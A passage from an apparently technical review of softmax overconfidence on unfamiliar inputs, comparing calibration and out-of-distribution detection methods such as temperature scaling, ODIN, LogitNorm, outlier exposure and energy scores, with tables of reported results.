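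Two errors among 3,618 random non-replicators is a rate of about 0.055%, which would give about 3 billion false replicators over the whole space, or some 83,000 for each real one. An estimate based on two errors is very uncertain, but a control experiment roughly agrees with it. Gupta and Adami let the search accept every change, whether or not confidence rose. The highest confidence seen in 300 queries then averaged 19% from random starts and 29% from repeated-instruction starts. At an error rate of 0.055%, 300 independent random programs would include at least one false replicator about 15% of the time. Confident mistakes are therefore rare among random programs, even though a short search almost always finds one.

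Gupta and Adami repeated the searches on six other types of classifier, all with test accuracy of at least 99.9%. The confidence figures below are averages of the highest value seen in 300 queries.

| Classifier | Confidence, repeated-instruction starts | Confidence, random starts | Searches whose best program really replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
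| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 76.55% | 100% | 0.5% and 1.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 96.64% | 96.64% | 3.1% and 3.6% |
| Random forest | 40.76% | 74.53% | 12.7% and 26.0% |

Changing the size or activation function of the original network made little difference. The lowest mean was 92.31%, for a larger network with repeated-instruction starts.

This breadth makes it hard to blame softmax alone. Logistic regression is a two-class softmax without hidden layers, so the failure does not require depth. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees instead of using softmax, and it was also fooled in many searches. Some of its confidence was justified, though, because searches using it found real replicators more often. The classifiers all had a suitable output for the fooling programs, since "non-replicator" was one of their two classes. They also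 shared a training set, whose roughly 29,000 non-replicators were a tiny sample of several trillion. Any of the fooling programs could have been in that sample, so they are out-of-distribution only in a loose sense.

Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026) report a similar mistake in *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*. They trained a language model to mark biomarkers in medical notes, such as the oestrogen receptor, which doctors abbreviate to "ER". In a sentence about a patient admitted to the ER, meaning the emergency room, the model marked "ER" as a biomarker with probability 0.999. Jiwani and colleagues attribute such scores to softmax, but here too the correct label, "other", was available.

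Gupta and Adami go further and conclude that all machine-learning methods share this weakness, but one task cannot establish that. They say only that their results suggest a similar vulnerability in their motivating example, the use of machine learning to look for life in samples from space. Such systems analyse chemical measurements, not sequences of instructions.

### Unfamiliar inputs that nobody searched for

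Hendrycks and Gimpel measured confidence on ordinary unfamiliar inputs. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 0.91, but MSP still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because the digits usually got higher values. The table shows some of their results for images and text.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
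| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The two columns of results measure different things. The mean MSP is the average confidence a user would see on a single prediction, and values above 0.9 would mislead anyone who read them as probabilities of being right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when every score is close to one. A system can therefore use MSP by comparing each score with those of familiar inputs, but a person who sees only a score of 0.91 cannot tell whether it is high or low for that network.

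Detection was worst when the unfamiliar inputs were most like the training data. In the weblog test, a network trained on newspaper text labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Weblogs use many of the same words as newspapers in much the same way, so the low AUROC is partly due to the similarity of the two sources. The five held-out newsgroups are a fairer example of near OOD, because their subjects were new.

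### Why confidence often falls

If MSP contained no information about familiarity, its AUROC would be about 0.5. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, collected results between 0.75 and 0.99 and asked why an ordinary network does so well without any part designed for the task. Their explanation starts from the last layer. Leaving out the constant terms, the logit of class k is

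zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ

where h is the list of features that the earlier layers produce, wₖ is the weight vector of class k, and θₖ is the angle between them. The length ‖h‖ measures how strongly the network responds to the input, and the cosine measures how well the features match the class.

Training produces features that respond to the patterns separating the known classes. An unrelated image contains fewer of these patterns, or contains them in unusual combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to match every class less well. Suppose the weight vectors for cat, dog and toad have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. A typical cat might have a feature vector of length 10 that points along the cat vector, giving logits of (10, −5, −5) and an MSP of 0.9999994. A lorry might have a feature vector of length 4, with a component of 2 along the cat vector and the rest in directions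 that affect no logit. Its logits are then (2, −1, −1) and its MSP is 0.909. The gap between the top two logits has fallen from 15 to 3, but the output still looks confident, much like the output for noise in the digit experiment.

The arrangement of the weight vectors matters too. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks usually spread them out evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between the classes. They fixed the last layer in different arrangements, trained the other layers on three classes of handwritten digit, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Test accuracy was above 99% every time, and gave almost no indication of how well confidence would detect the clothing. The AUROC for detection was 0.989 with evenly spread weights and 0.986 with ordinary training, but between 0.695 and 0.736 with three poor arrangements.

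In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels. The images it assigned to each class with the most confidence looked like noisy versions of that digit. We would expect this if the network responds mainly to features of its classes, but these top examples do not show how many other images also got high confidence.

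Kang and colleagues tested whether predictions drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, using eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier it was to distinguish, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the best constant guess, which they call the optimal constant solution.

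They explain the drift much as Pearce and colleagues do. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that match the weights of the later layers less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constant terms dominate the output. When they replaced the signal in a late layer with zero, the remaining constants gave roughly the optimal constant solution. Networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither all behaved similarly on digits and CIFAR-10. This is evidence against the suggestion by Rocha and colleagues that normalisation layers explain the drift, at least on their own.

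Most of the classification tests in this study changed the appearance of known classes, for example by using sketches or blurred images, rather than introducing new ones. The results are therefore better evidence about covariate shift than about a lorry shown to an animal classifier. For one dataset of product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, which may have lowered the average confidence.

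There were exceptions. Digits altered by an adversarial attack, which deliberately changes an image to cause an error, produced longer features than the originals and predictions further from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but away from it when they contained speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because the speckles resembled wrinkles.

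Feature length also helps explain how the theorem about ReLU networks, the drift towards a constant and the fooling images can all apply to the same network. Multiplying an input by a large number multiplies its features by roughly the same number. If the lorry's features became ten times longer, the gap between its top logits would rise from 3 to 30 and its MSP would be almost one. An ordinary photograph of a lorry is not scaled up like this, and its features are usually shorter than a cat's. A search can raise confidence again by finding an input that matches the learned features unusually well.

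### Extrapolation and overlapping features

Confidence does not always fall on unfamiliar inputs, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why. One cause is extrapolation, where an input's features lie outside the training clusters but in a region of high confidence. Another is feature overlap, where the features lie inside a training cluster. No method that uses only those features can detect an overlap, whether or not its outputs add up to one.

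They trained a network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They calculated the AUROC of softmax entropy, then compared it with that of a density score, which estimates the density of the training features and treats low density as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. They attributed softmax entropy's lower AUROC to extrapolation and to overlap between the known classes, which also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. They attributed the density score's remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

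| Training data | AUROC of softmax entropy | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Clothing | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

On average, feature overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation, although extrapolation was the larger problem for the two simple greyscale datasets and overlap for the three colour datasets. The method counts every error in the density estimate as feature overlap, so it may overstate overlap's share of the problem.

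Networks pretrained on ImageNet did much better. After fine-tuning on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean leaves, their average AUROC was 0.995 with softmax entropy and almost exactly 1 with the density score. Richer features probably helped, but these five subjects are also easy to tell apart. The study did not test new classes that closely resemble the training classes.

### Gestures and tumours

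Zhao and Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features*, measured how often a network gives high confidence to inputs from new classes that do resemble the old ones. Their network recognises hand gestures from the way a moving body disturbs WiFi signals. They trained it on five gestures, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each of the six had been the unknown one. The network assigned 49.7% to 74.3% of the unknown examples, depending on the gesture, to a known gesture with a confidence above 0.8. Mean confidence was 0.760 to 0.834 for unknown gestures and 0.903 to 0.913 for known ones.

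The percentages are real frequencies because nobody searched for these inputs, but they cover only six gestures and one network design. Zhao and Wang blame softmax normalisation, but their plots of the network's features show the unknown gestures scattered in and around the clusters of known ones, which points to feature overlap. They argue against a geometric explanation because the distance between the centre of an unknown class and the nearest known centre did not predict how hard the gesture was to detect. That distance is a crude measure, since two widely spread groups can overlap even when their centres are far apart.

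In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied networks that identify tumours from chemical marks on DNA. They collected 33 clinical samples of tumour types missing from the training data. An existing classifier gave 14 of them a score above 0.9, the threshold for clinical use. This shows that overconfidence occurs with real patients' samples, but 14 out of 33 doesn't estimate how often, because Alom and colleagues chose samples that a deployed model was known to have misclassified.

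In a larger test with less selection, a network trained on sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) tended to give brain tumours lower probabilities than it gave sarcomas. A network trained on brain tumours gave the unfamiliar sarcomas a wide range of probabilities, including high ones, so a confidence threshold would have caught only some of them.

Many validation studies cannot measure how often a network is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, because they include none. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* tested a classifier with three possible diagnoses for use in emergency departments. One misclassified image had a recorded probability of 1.00, so no confidence threshold would have caught it. The classifier would have had to label any other skin condition as one of its three diagnoses, but the external test images included no other conditions,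 so the study could not measure its confidence on them.

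## Can softmax be kept and its confidence corrected?

Several remedies for overconfidence keep the softmax output. The simplest adjusts a single number after training. More complex ones change the loss, add out-of-distribution examples to the training data, or combine the classifier with a model of the training distribution.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

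pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability, and a temperature below 1 raises it. For logits of (10, 5, 0), the top probability is 0.993 at T = 1 and 0.665 at T = 5. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Developers fit T after training, on labelled familiar examples that the network has not seen. They leave the weights alone and choose the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. If s = 1/T, the loss for one example changes with s at the rate Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z_y, where y is the correct class. At the best temperature these rates average to zero, so

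average of z_y = average of Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ

The left side is the average logit of the correct class. The right side is what that average would be if the network's probabilities were accurate. If the network is overconfident, the right side is larger, so fitting raises T.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest correction they tested, and often the most effective. Later measurements on familiar data support this finding. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%, with similar reductions for three other networks.

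Corrections more flexible than temperature scaling can fit familiar data better, but they may widen some gaps between logits. *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) allows only functions that shrink every gap, as a temperature above 1 does. Such functions always lower the top probability and raise the entropy. In the paper, these functions improved calibration on familiar data and matched temperature scaling at OOD detection.

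### Why the fit does not carry over

The temperature is fitted to an average over familiar examples, so the fit doesn't constrain confidence on other inputs. Suppose the best temperature for a set of animal photographs is 2, and the network gives a photograph of a lorry logits of (20, 10, 0). Dividing these by 2 gives (10, 5, 0), which still produces a confidence of 0.993. A higher temperature would lower this number but make the network underconfident about animals.

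An input from outside the training classes has no correct label, so researchers test calibration under covariate shift instead, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an early large comparison of this kind. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that, in that comparison, corrections fitted after training fell short under shift, while ensembles stayed calibrated.

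In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on familiar images, rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet, and temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016. An older vision transformer improved less, from 0.038 to 0.021.

They then applied 19 types of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five severity levels. For EVA, another of the newer models, a temperature fitted on clean images increased ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. Corruption reduces accuracy more than it reduces confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated as the images get worse. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so the same corruption then makes the model overconfident.

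This advantage disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT, a third newer model, on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration worsened with corruption, as it had in older networks. The researchers suggest that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, not from the design of the networks.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images barely changed one model's ECE on cloudy ones, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

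Adding unrelated images to the fitting data can help. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, ranging from animal photographs to mammograms. They added about one photograph of a texture for every ten familiar images used for fitting. This improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar data. A likely reason is that the textures raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. For ensembles, the textures often worsened calibration even under shift, and it worked better to fit a temperature for each network on familiar data before averaging.

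### ODIN and very high temperatures

Temperature scaling can also help with OOD detection, but the useful temperatures are much higher than those for calibration. Let gⱼ be the gap between the largest logit and logit j. The top probability is then 1 / Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T). When T is large, exp(−gⱼ/T) is close to 1 − gⱼ/T, which gives

top probability ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (largest logit − mean logit)/T)

At high temperature, MSP therefore ranks inputs by how far the largest logit lies above the mean. At T = 1 it depends mostly on the gap to the runner-up. The two can disagree, as when an animal photograph resembles two classes:

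| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | Largest minus mean logit | MSP at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog that resembles a cat | (8, 10, 0) | 0.881 | 4 | 0.3347 |
| Lorry | (2, −1, −1) | 0.909 | 2 | 0.3340 |

The scores wrongly rank the lorry as more familiar than the dog at T = 1, but rank them correctly at T = 1,000. Both scores at T = 1,000 are close to 1/3, so they are useful for ranking but not as probabilities. A high temperature also does not recover the overall level of the logits, since adding a constant to all of them raises the largest and the mean equally and leaves the score unchanged.

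*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, an OOD detector that combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. ODIN moves each pixel slightly in the direction that would raise the top probability. This tends to raise the score of a familiar image more than that of an unfamiliar one, which separates the two groups further. According to Salehi and colleagues, the temperature usually contributes more than the change to the image, and the exact temperature matters little once it is high enough for the approximation above to hold.

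ODIN requires no retraining, but its developers used OOD images to choose its settings. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), they tried 21 sizes of pixel change on an equal mix of familiar and OOD images, and repeated this for each OOD dataset. The results therefore depend on developers knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. *Generalized ODIN* removes this requirement by setting the size of the pixel change without OOD images.

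### Training without rewarding larger logits

Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger logits after the network has learned the right answers. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, removed this reward by dividing the logits by their length during training. Their loss, LogitNorm, is

L = −log [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / (τ‖z‖))]

where ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits, and τ is a fixed number. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0) both become (0.894, 0.447, 0) before the division by τ, so multiplying all the logits by five no longer changes the loss. The network can reduce it only by changing the direction of the logits.

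The choice of τ matters because the normalised logits lie between −1/τ and 1/τ, so no two can differ by more than 2/τ. With K classes, the loss therefore cannot fall below log(1 + (K − 1)exp(−2/τ)). For ten classes and τ = 1, this bound is about 0.80, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which makes the bound practically zero, so LogitNorm still allows very confident outputs during training.

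At test time, Wei and colleagues applied ordinary softmax to the original logits, so the length of the logit vector again affected the confidence. In one example, a familiar image got a confidence of 0.66 and an unfamiliar one 0.14, whereas ordinary training gave both about 1.0. The loss does not require familiar images to have longer logit vectors than unfamiliar ones, so any such difference is a by-product of training.

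Detection improved substantially on some datasets. With MSP as the score, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 49.5% to 15.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 on house numbers fell from 50.3% to 8.0%, but the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 on one set of scenes fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. All six datasets consisted of scenes, textures or house numbers, so these tests did not cover near-OOD inputs.

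Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm can damage the features from which the last layer computes the logits. They describe two kinds of collapse:

- The features of familiar images vary in only a few directions, so the network loses information that could distinguish inputs.
- The features of unfamiliar images gather near the origin, which also happens with ordinary training but which LogitNorm encourages.

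They trace the problem to the divisor. The length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector h, so dividing by it ties the loss to the distance from the origin. Their version, ELogitNorm, divides by the average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class m and the other classes:

D(h) = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ₘ |(wₘ − wⱼ)·h + bₘ − bⱼ| / ‖wₘ − wⱼ‖

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the last layer's weights and constant for class j. The length of h is zero only at the origin, whereas D(h) is zero wherever all the boundaries between the predicted class and the other classes meet. With a 512-dimensional h and ten classes, these points form a 503-dimensional set, so the loss no longer draws feature vectors towards a single point. ELogitNorm also has no τ to tune.

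The table shows the AUROC of MSP after training with each loss.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.845 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.936 |
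| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.769 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.852 | 0.915 | 0.932 |

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm both improved far OOD detection on every dataset. On near OOD inputs, LogitNorm did worse than cross-entropy on three of the four datasets, and ELogitNorm made up most of that gap or slightly more than all of it. After long training, ELogitNorm was about as accurate as cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and slightly more accurate on ImageNet-200. These experiments used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, so they do not show how much a large pretrained model would gain.

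With either loss, the probabilities can be badly calibrated if softmax is applied to the logits without the division used in training. When Ding and colleagues did this with a LogitNorm network on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 58.7% because the network's confidence was far too low. Dividing the logits as in training reduced the ECE to 4.1%. For ELogitNorm, the division reduced it from 26.7% to 1.8%. The ECE with ordinary training was 3.3%.

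### Do extra losses improve calibration?

Other changes to training aim directly at calibration. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and divides the difference among the other classes. With three classes and 5% smoothing, the targets are 0.967, 0.017 and 0.017. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit is 4.06 above the others, and larger gaps increase it. Entropy regularisation rewards spreading probability among the classes. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) adds an "unknown" class to improve calibration.

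Roschewitz and colleagues found that, without correction after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of their eight datasets. When they corrected the outputs after training, no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, also question the value of extra losses. Their classifier compares an image's features with a learned prototype for each class. They removed four extra losses one at a time, including one that widens the gap between the two best-matching classes and one that pulls images of the same class together. ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.0244 with all four losses and between 0.0225 and 0.0238 with any one missing. They trained each version only three times, too few to rule out small benefits, and did not test LogitNorm or training on outliers.

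The simplified VOLTA, without the four losses, had an ECE of 0.010, lower than any other method in the comparison. The comparison is uneven, though, because VOLTA used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while its competitors were small networks trained from scratch. Despite its better calibration, VOLTA was worse at out-of-distribution detection than a network that averages predictions over random dropout, with an AUROC of 0.802 against 0.842 for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

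### Training on outliers

None of these losses tells the network what to do with an unfamiliar input. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds examples from outside the known classes and trains the network to give them uniform probabilities. For a familiar example x with correct class y and an outlier x′, the loss is

L = −log p_y(x) − (α/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

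apart from a constant, where α sets the weight of the outliers. The second term pushes the logit of class k by 1/K − pₖ for each outlier, multiplied by α. If a lorry has logits of (2, 1, 0) and α = 1, the pushes are −0.332, +0.089 and +0.243. They shrink the gaps until every class gets 1/3. Like the pushes from ordinary cross-entropy, they add up to zero, so they do not directly lower the common level of the logits. Some researchers use outliers to train an energy score or an added outlier class instead.

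Outlier exposure needs a collection of outliers that contains none of the known classes, and its effect on other inputs depends on what the network learns from that collection. Hein and colleagues proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which needs no such collection. It starts from noise images, searches near each one for the image that the network classifies most confidently, and trains the network to lower that confidence. The search adds computation to every training step, but it extends the training to a small region around each noise image.

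Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, generate outliers from the training images. They first use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to turn each image into a short list of numbers. They then divide this compressed space into one region per training image and find neighbouring regions whose images point in very different directions from the origin. They blend each such pair of images in the compressed space and reconstruct the result, which often mixes features of several classes. These blends, called OTIS, make up half of each training batch, and the classifier learns to give them uniform probabilities.

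Tang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives the test error and the mean MSP, which should be high for the CIFAR-10 test images and close to 0.10 for all other inputs.

| | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | ACET | OTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 5.79% | 6.80% | 6.87% | 7.52% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
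| House numbers | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Textures | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Uniform noise | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

ACET removed overconfidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence, but barely changed the results for images of house numbers. Outlier exposure lowered confidence most on uniform noise, less on house numbers and textures, and only slightly on CIFAR-100 and adversarial noise. OTIS generalised further, but its test error rose by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100, although the OTIS paper describes accuracy as preserved.

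Near-OOD inputs remained difficult. For models trained on CIFAR-100, mean confidence on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.56 with ordinary training to 0.65 with either outlier exposure or ACET, and to 0.62 with OTIS. Confidence on familiar images hardly changed, so training on outliers narrowed the gap between the two averages.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that uniform targets discard useful information. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus should look more like a truck than a cat, but outlier exposure trains the network to give all three the same probability. The AOE method instead uses the network's own prediction at a temperature above 1 as the target, and learns the temperature during training. For an outlier with logits of (2, 1, 0) and a temperature of 2, the targets are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The downward push on the top logit is then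 0.16, compared with 0.33 for uniform targets.

On CIFAR-10, AOE reduced FPR95 by 2.4 percentage points on near-OOD inputs and 2.5 points on far-OOD inputs compared with outlier exposure. The reductions were 0.6 and 9.1 points on CIFAR-100, and 2.0 and 2.1 points on ImageNet-200. AOE changes only the outliers' labels, so it still needs a collection of outliers.

### A bound on confidence far from the data

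Training on examples cannot guarantee low confidence everywhere. Meinke and Hein obtained a guarantee in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2020) by combining a classifier with two density models, one for familiar inputs and one for outliers. Let qₖ(x) be the classifier's softmax output, and let r(x) be the ratio of the two densities, each multiplied by the assumed share of such inputs:

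r(x) = p(familiar) p(x | familiar) / (p(outlier) p(x | outlier))

If an outlier is equally likely to get any label, the rules of probability give

pₖ(x) = (r(x) qₖ(x) + 1/K) / (r(x) + 1)

These outputs still add up to one. Since qₖ(x) cannot exceed 1, no class can have a probability above (r(x) + 1/K) / (r(x) + 1), however confident the original classifier is. With ten classes, this limit is 0.991 at r = 100, 0.55 at r = 1 and 0.109 at r = 0.01.

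The remaining step is to make r fall to zero far from the data. Meinke and Hein built each density from bell curves, each depending only on the distance to its centre, and made the widest outlier curve wider than every familiar one. Suppose there is one familiar curve of width 1 and one outlier curve of width 2, both centred at zero in one dimension, and the two kinds of input are equally common. Then r = 2 exp(−3d²/8) at distance d, and with ten classes the limit on confidence is 0.70 at the centre, 0.16 at a distance of 3 and 0.1002 at a distance of 5.

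Meinke and Hein also extend the guarantee to every input within a chosen distance R of x by calculating the largest familiar density and the smallest outlier density possible within that distance. No image in that region, even one chosen to fool the network, can then receive confidence above the resulting limit. By contrast, an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches one as almost any input is scaled up.

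The bound does little to limit confidence on near OOD inputs because r can still be large for them. With the same two bell curves in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, a typical familiar point lies about 55 from the centre, but r does not fall to 1 until a distance of about 75. At 60, the bound is practically one, so the classifier can be as confident as before. Photographs of new classes are often about as close to the training images, pixel by pixel, as photographs of known classes.

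Tang and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They tested the method with and without a collection of outliers. On CIFAR-10, both versions reduced confidence to 0.10 for uniform and adversarial noise, but images from CIFAR-100 still got 0.81 and 0.76, compared with 0.86 after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the version with outliers still gave adversarial noise a mean confidence of 0.47. The version without them reduced this to 0.01, but its test error was 50.7%, more than twice the 23.0% of ordinary training.

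## What do energy and distance scores recover that softmax discards?

Softmax divides each exponentiated logit by the sum of them all, and this division removes the overall level of the logits. The energy score keeps the sum and uses it as a score in its own right:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A low energy counts as a sign of a familiar input. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the free energy of a system. Taking the logarithm of the top softmax probability shows how energy and MSP are related:

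log MSP = log [exp(z_max) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)] = E(x) + z_max

The logits (8, 4, 4) and (−8, −12, −12) have the same MSP, 0.965, but their energies are −8.04 and 7.96, a difference of 16. For both lists, the energy and the largest logit add up to −0.04, the logarithm of the MSP.

Energy can also correct a wrong ranking. The dog that resembled a cat, with logits (8, 10, 0), had an MSP of 0.881, below the 0.909 of the lorry, with logits (2, −1, −1). The dog's energy is −10.13 and the lorry's is −2.09, so energy correctly ranks the dog as more familiar.

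### Early results

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing MSP with energy, which requires no retraining. They argue that familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two, as log MSP does, cancels much of the difference that a detector needs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above, the largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so nearly all of the difference in energy comes from the largest logit.

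The table shows their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (iSUN) | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| House numbers | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
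| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

Replacing MSP with energy lowered average FPR95 by 18 percentage points but raised average AUROC by only 0.01, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. FPR95 is measured at one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them, so if energy accepts fewer textures at the 95% threshold and still has a lower AUROC, it must accept more textures than MSP at some stricter thresholds. Some textures therefore get lower energies than many real CIFAR-10 images.

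The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%. None of the six datasets is near OOD for CIFAR-10. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) reports a later test with a different network, in which energy had an AUROC of 0.876 on near OOD and 0.912 on far OOD. Ding and colleagues had measured 0.880 and 0.907 for MSP with the same type of network and similar test sets, so energy's advantage on CIFAR-10 may be slight.

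### Training the energy gap

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier with outlier data. They added this penalty to the usual cross-entropy, averaging each term over its own examples:

λ [max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

Here x is a familiar image, x′ is an outlier, and m_in and m_out are fixed targets. For CIFAR-10 the best targets were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, with λ = 0.1. A familiar image with an energy of −15 is 8 above its target and adds 64 to the bracket, while an outlier with an energy of −8 is 3 below its target and adds 9. Familiar images at or below m_in and outliers at or above m_out add nothing.

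Adding the same constant to every logit changes this penalty but leaves the cross-entropy and outlier exposure losses unchanged. The penalty therefore trains the level of the logits directly, at least on the familiar images and the outliers in the collection.

Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU and reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure on the same data. Test error stayed close to 5%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell to 47.6%, compared with 58.1% for outlier exposure, but it was still 57% for textures and 67% for one set of scenes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so the results do not show the variation between runs.

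### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues describe energy as aligned with the density of the training data, which would make it more than a convenient score. The idea goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They read each logit as an unnormalised joint probability of an input and a class:

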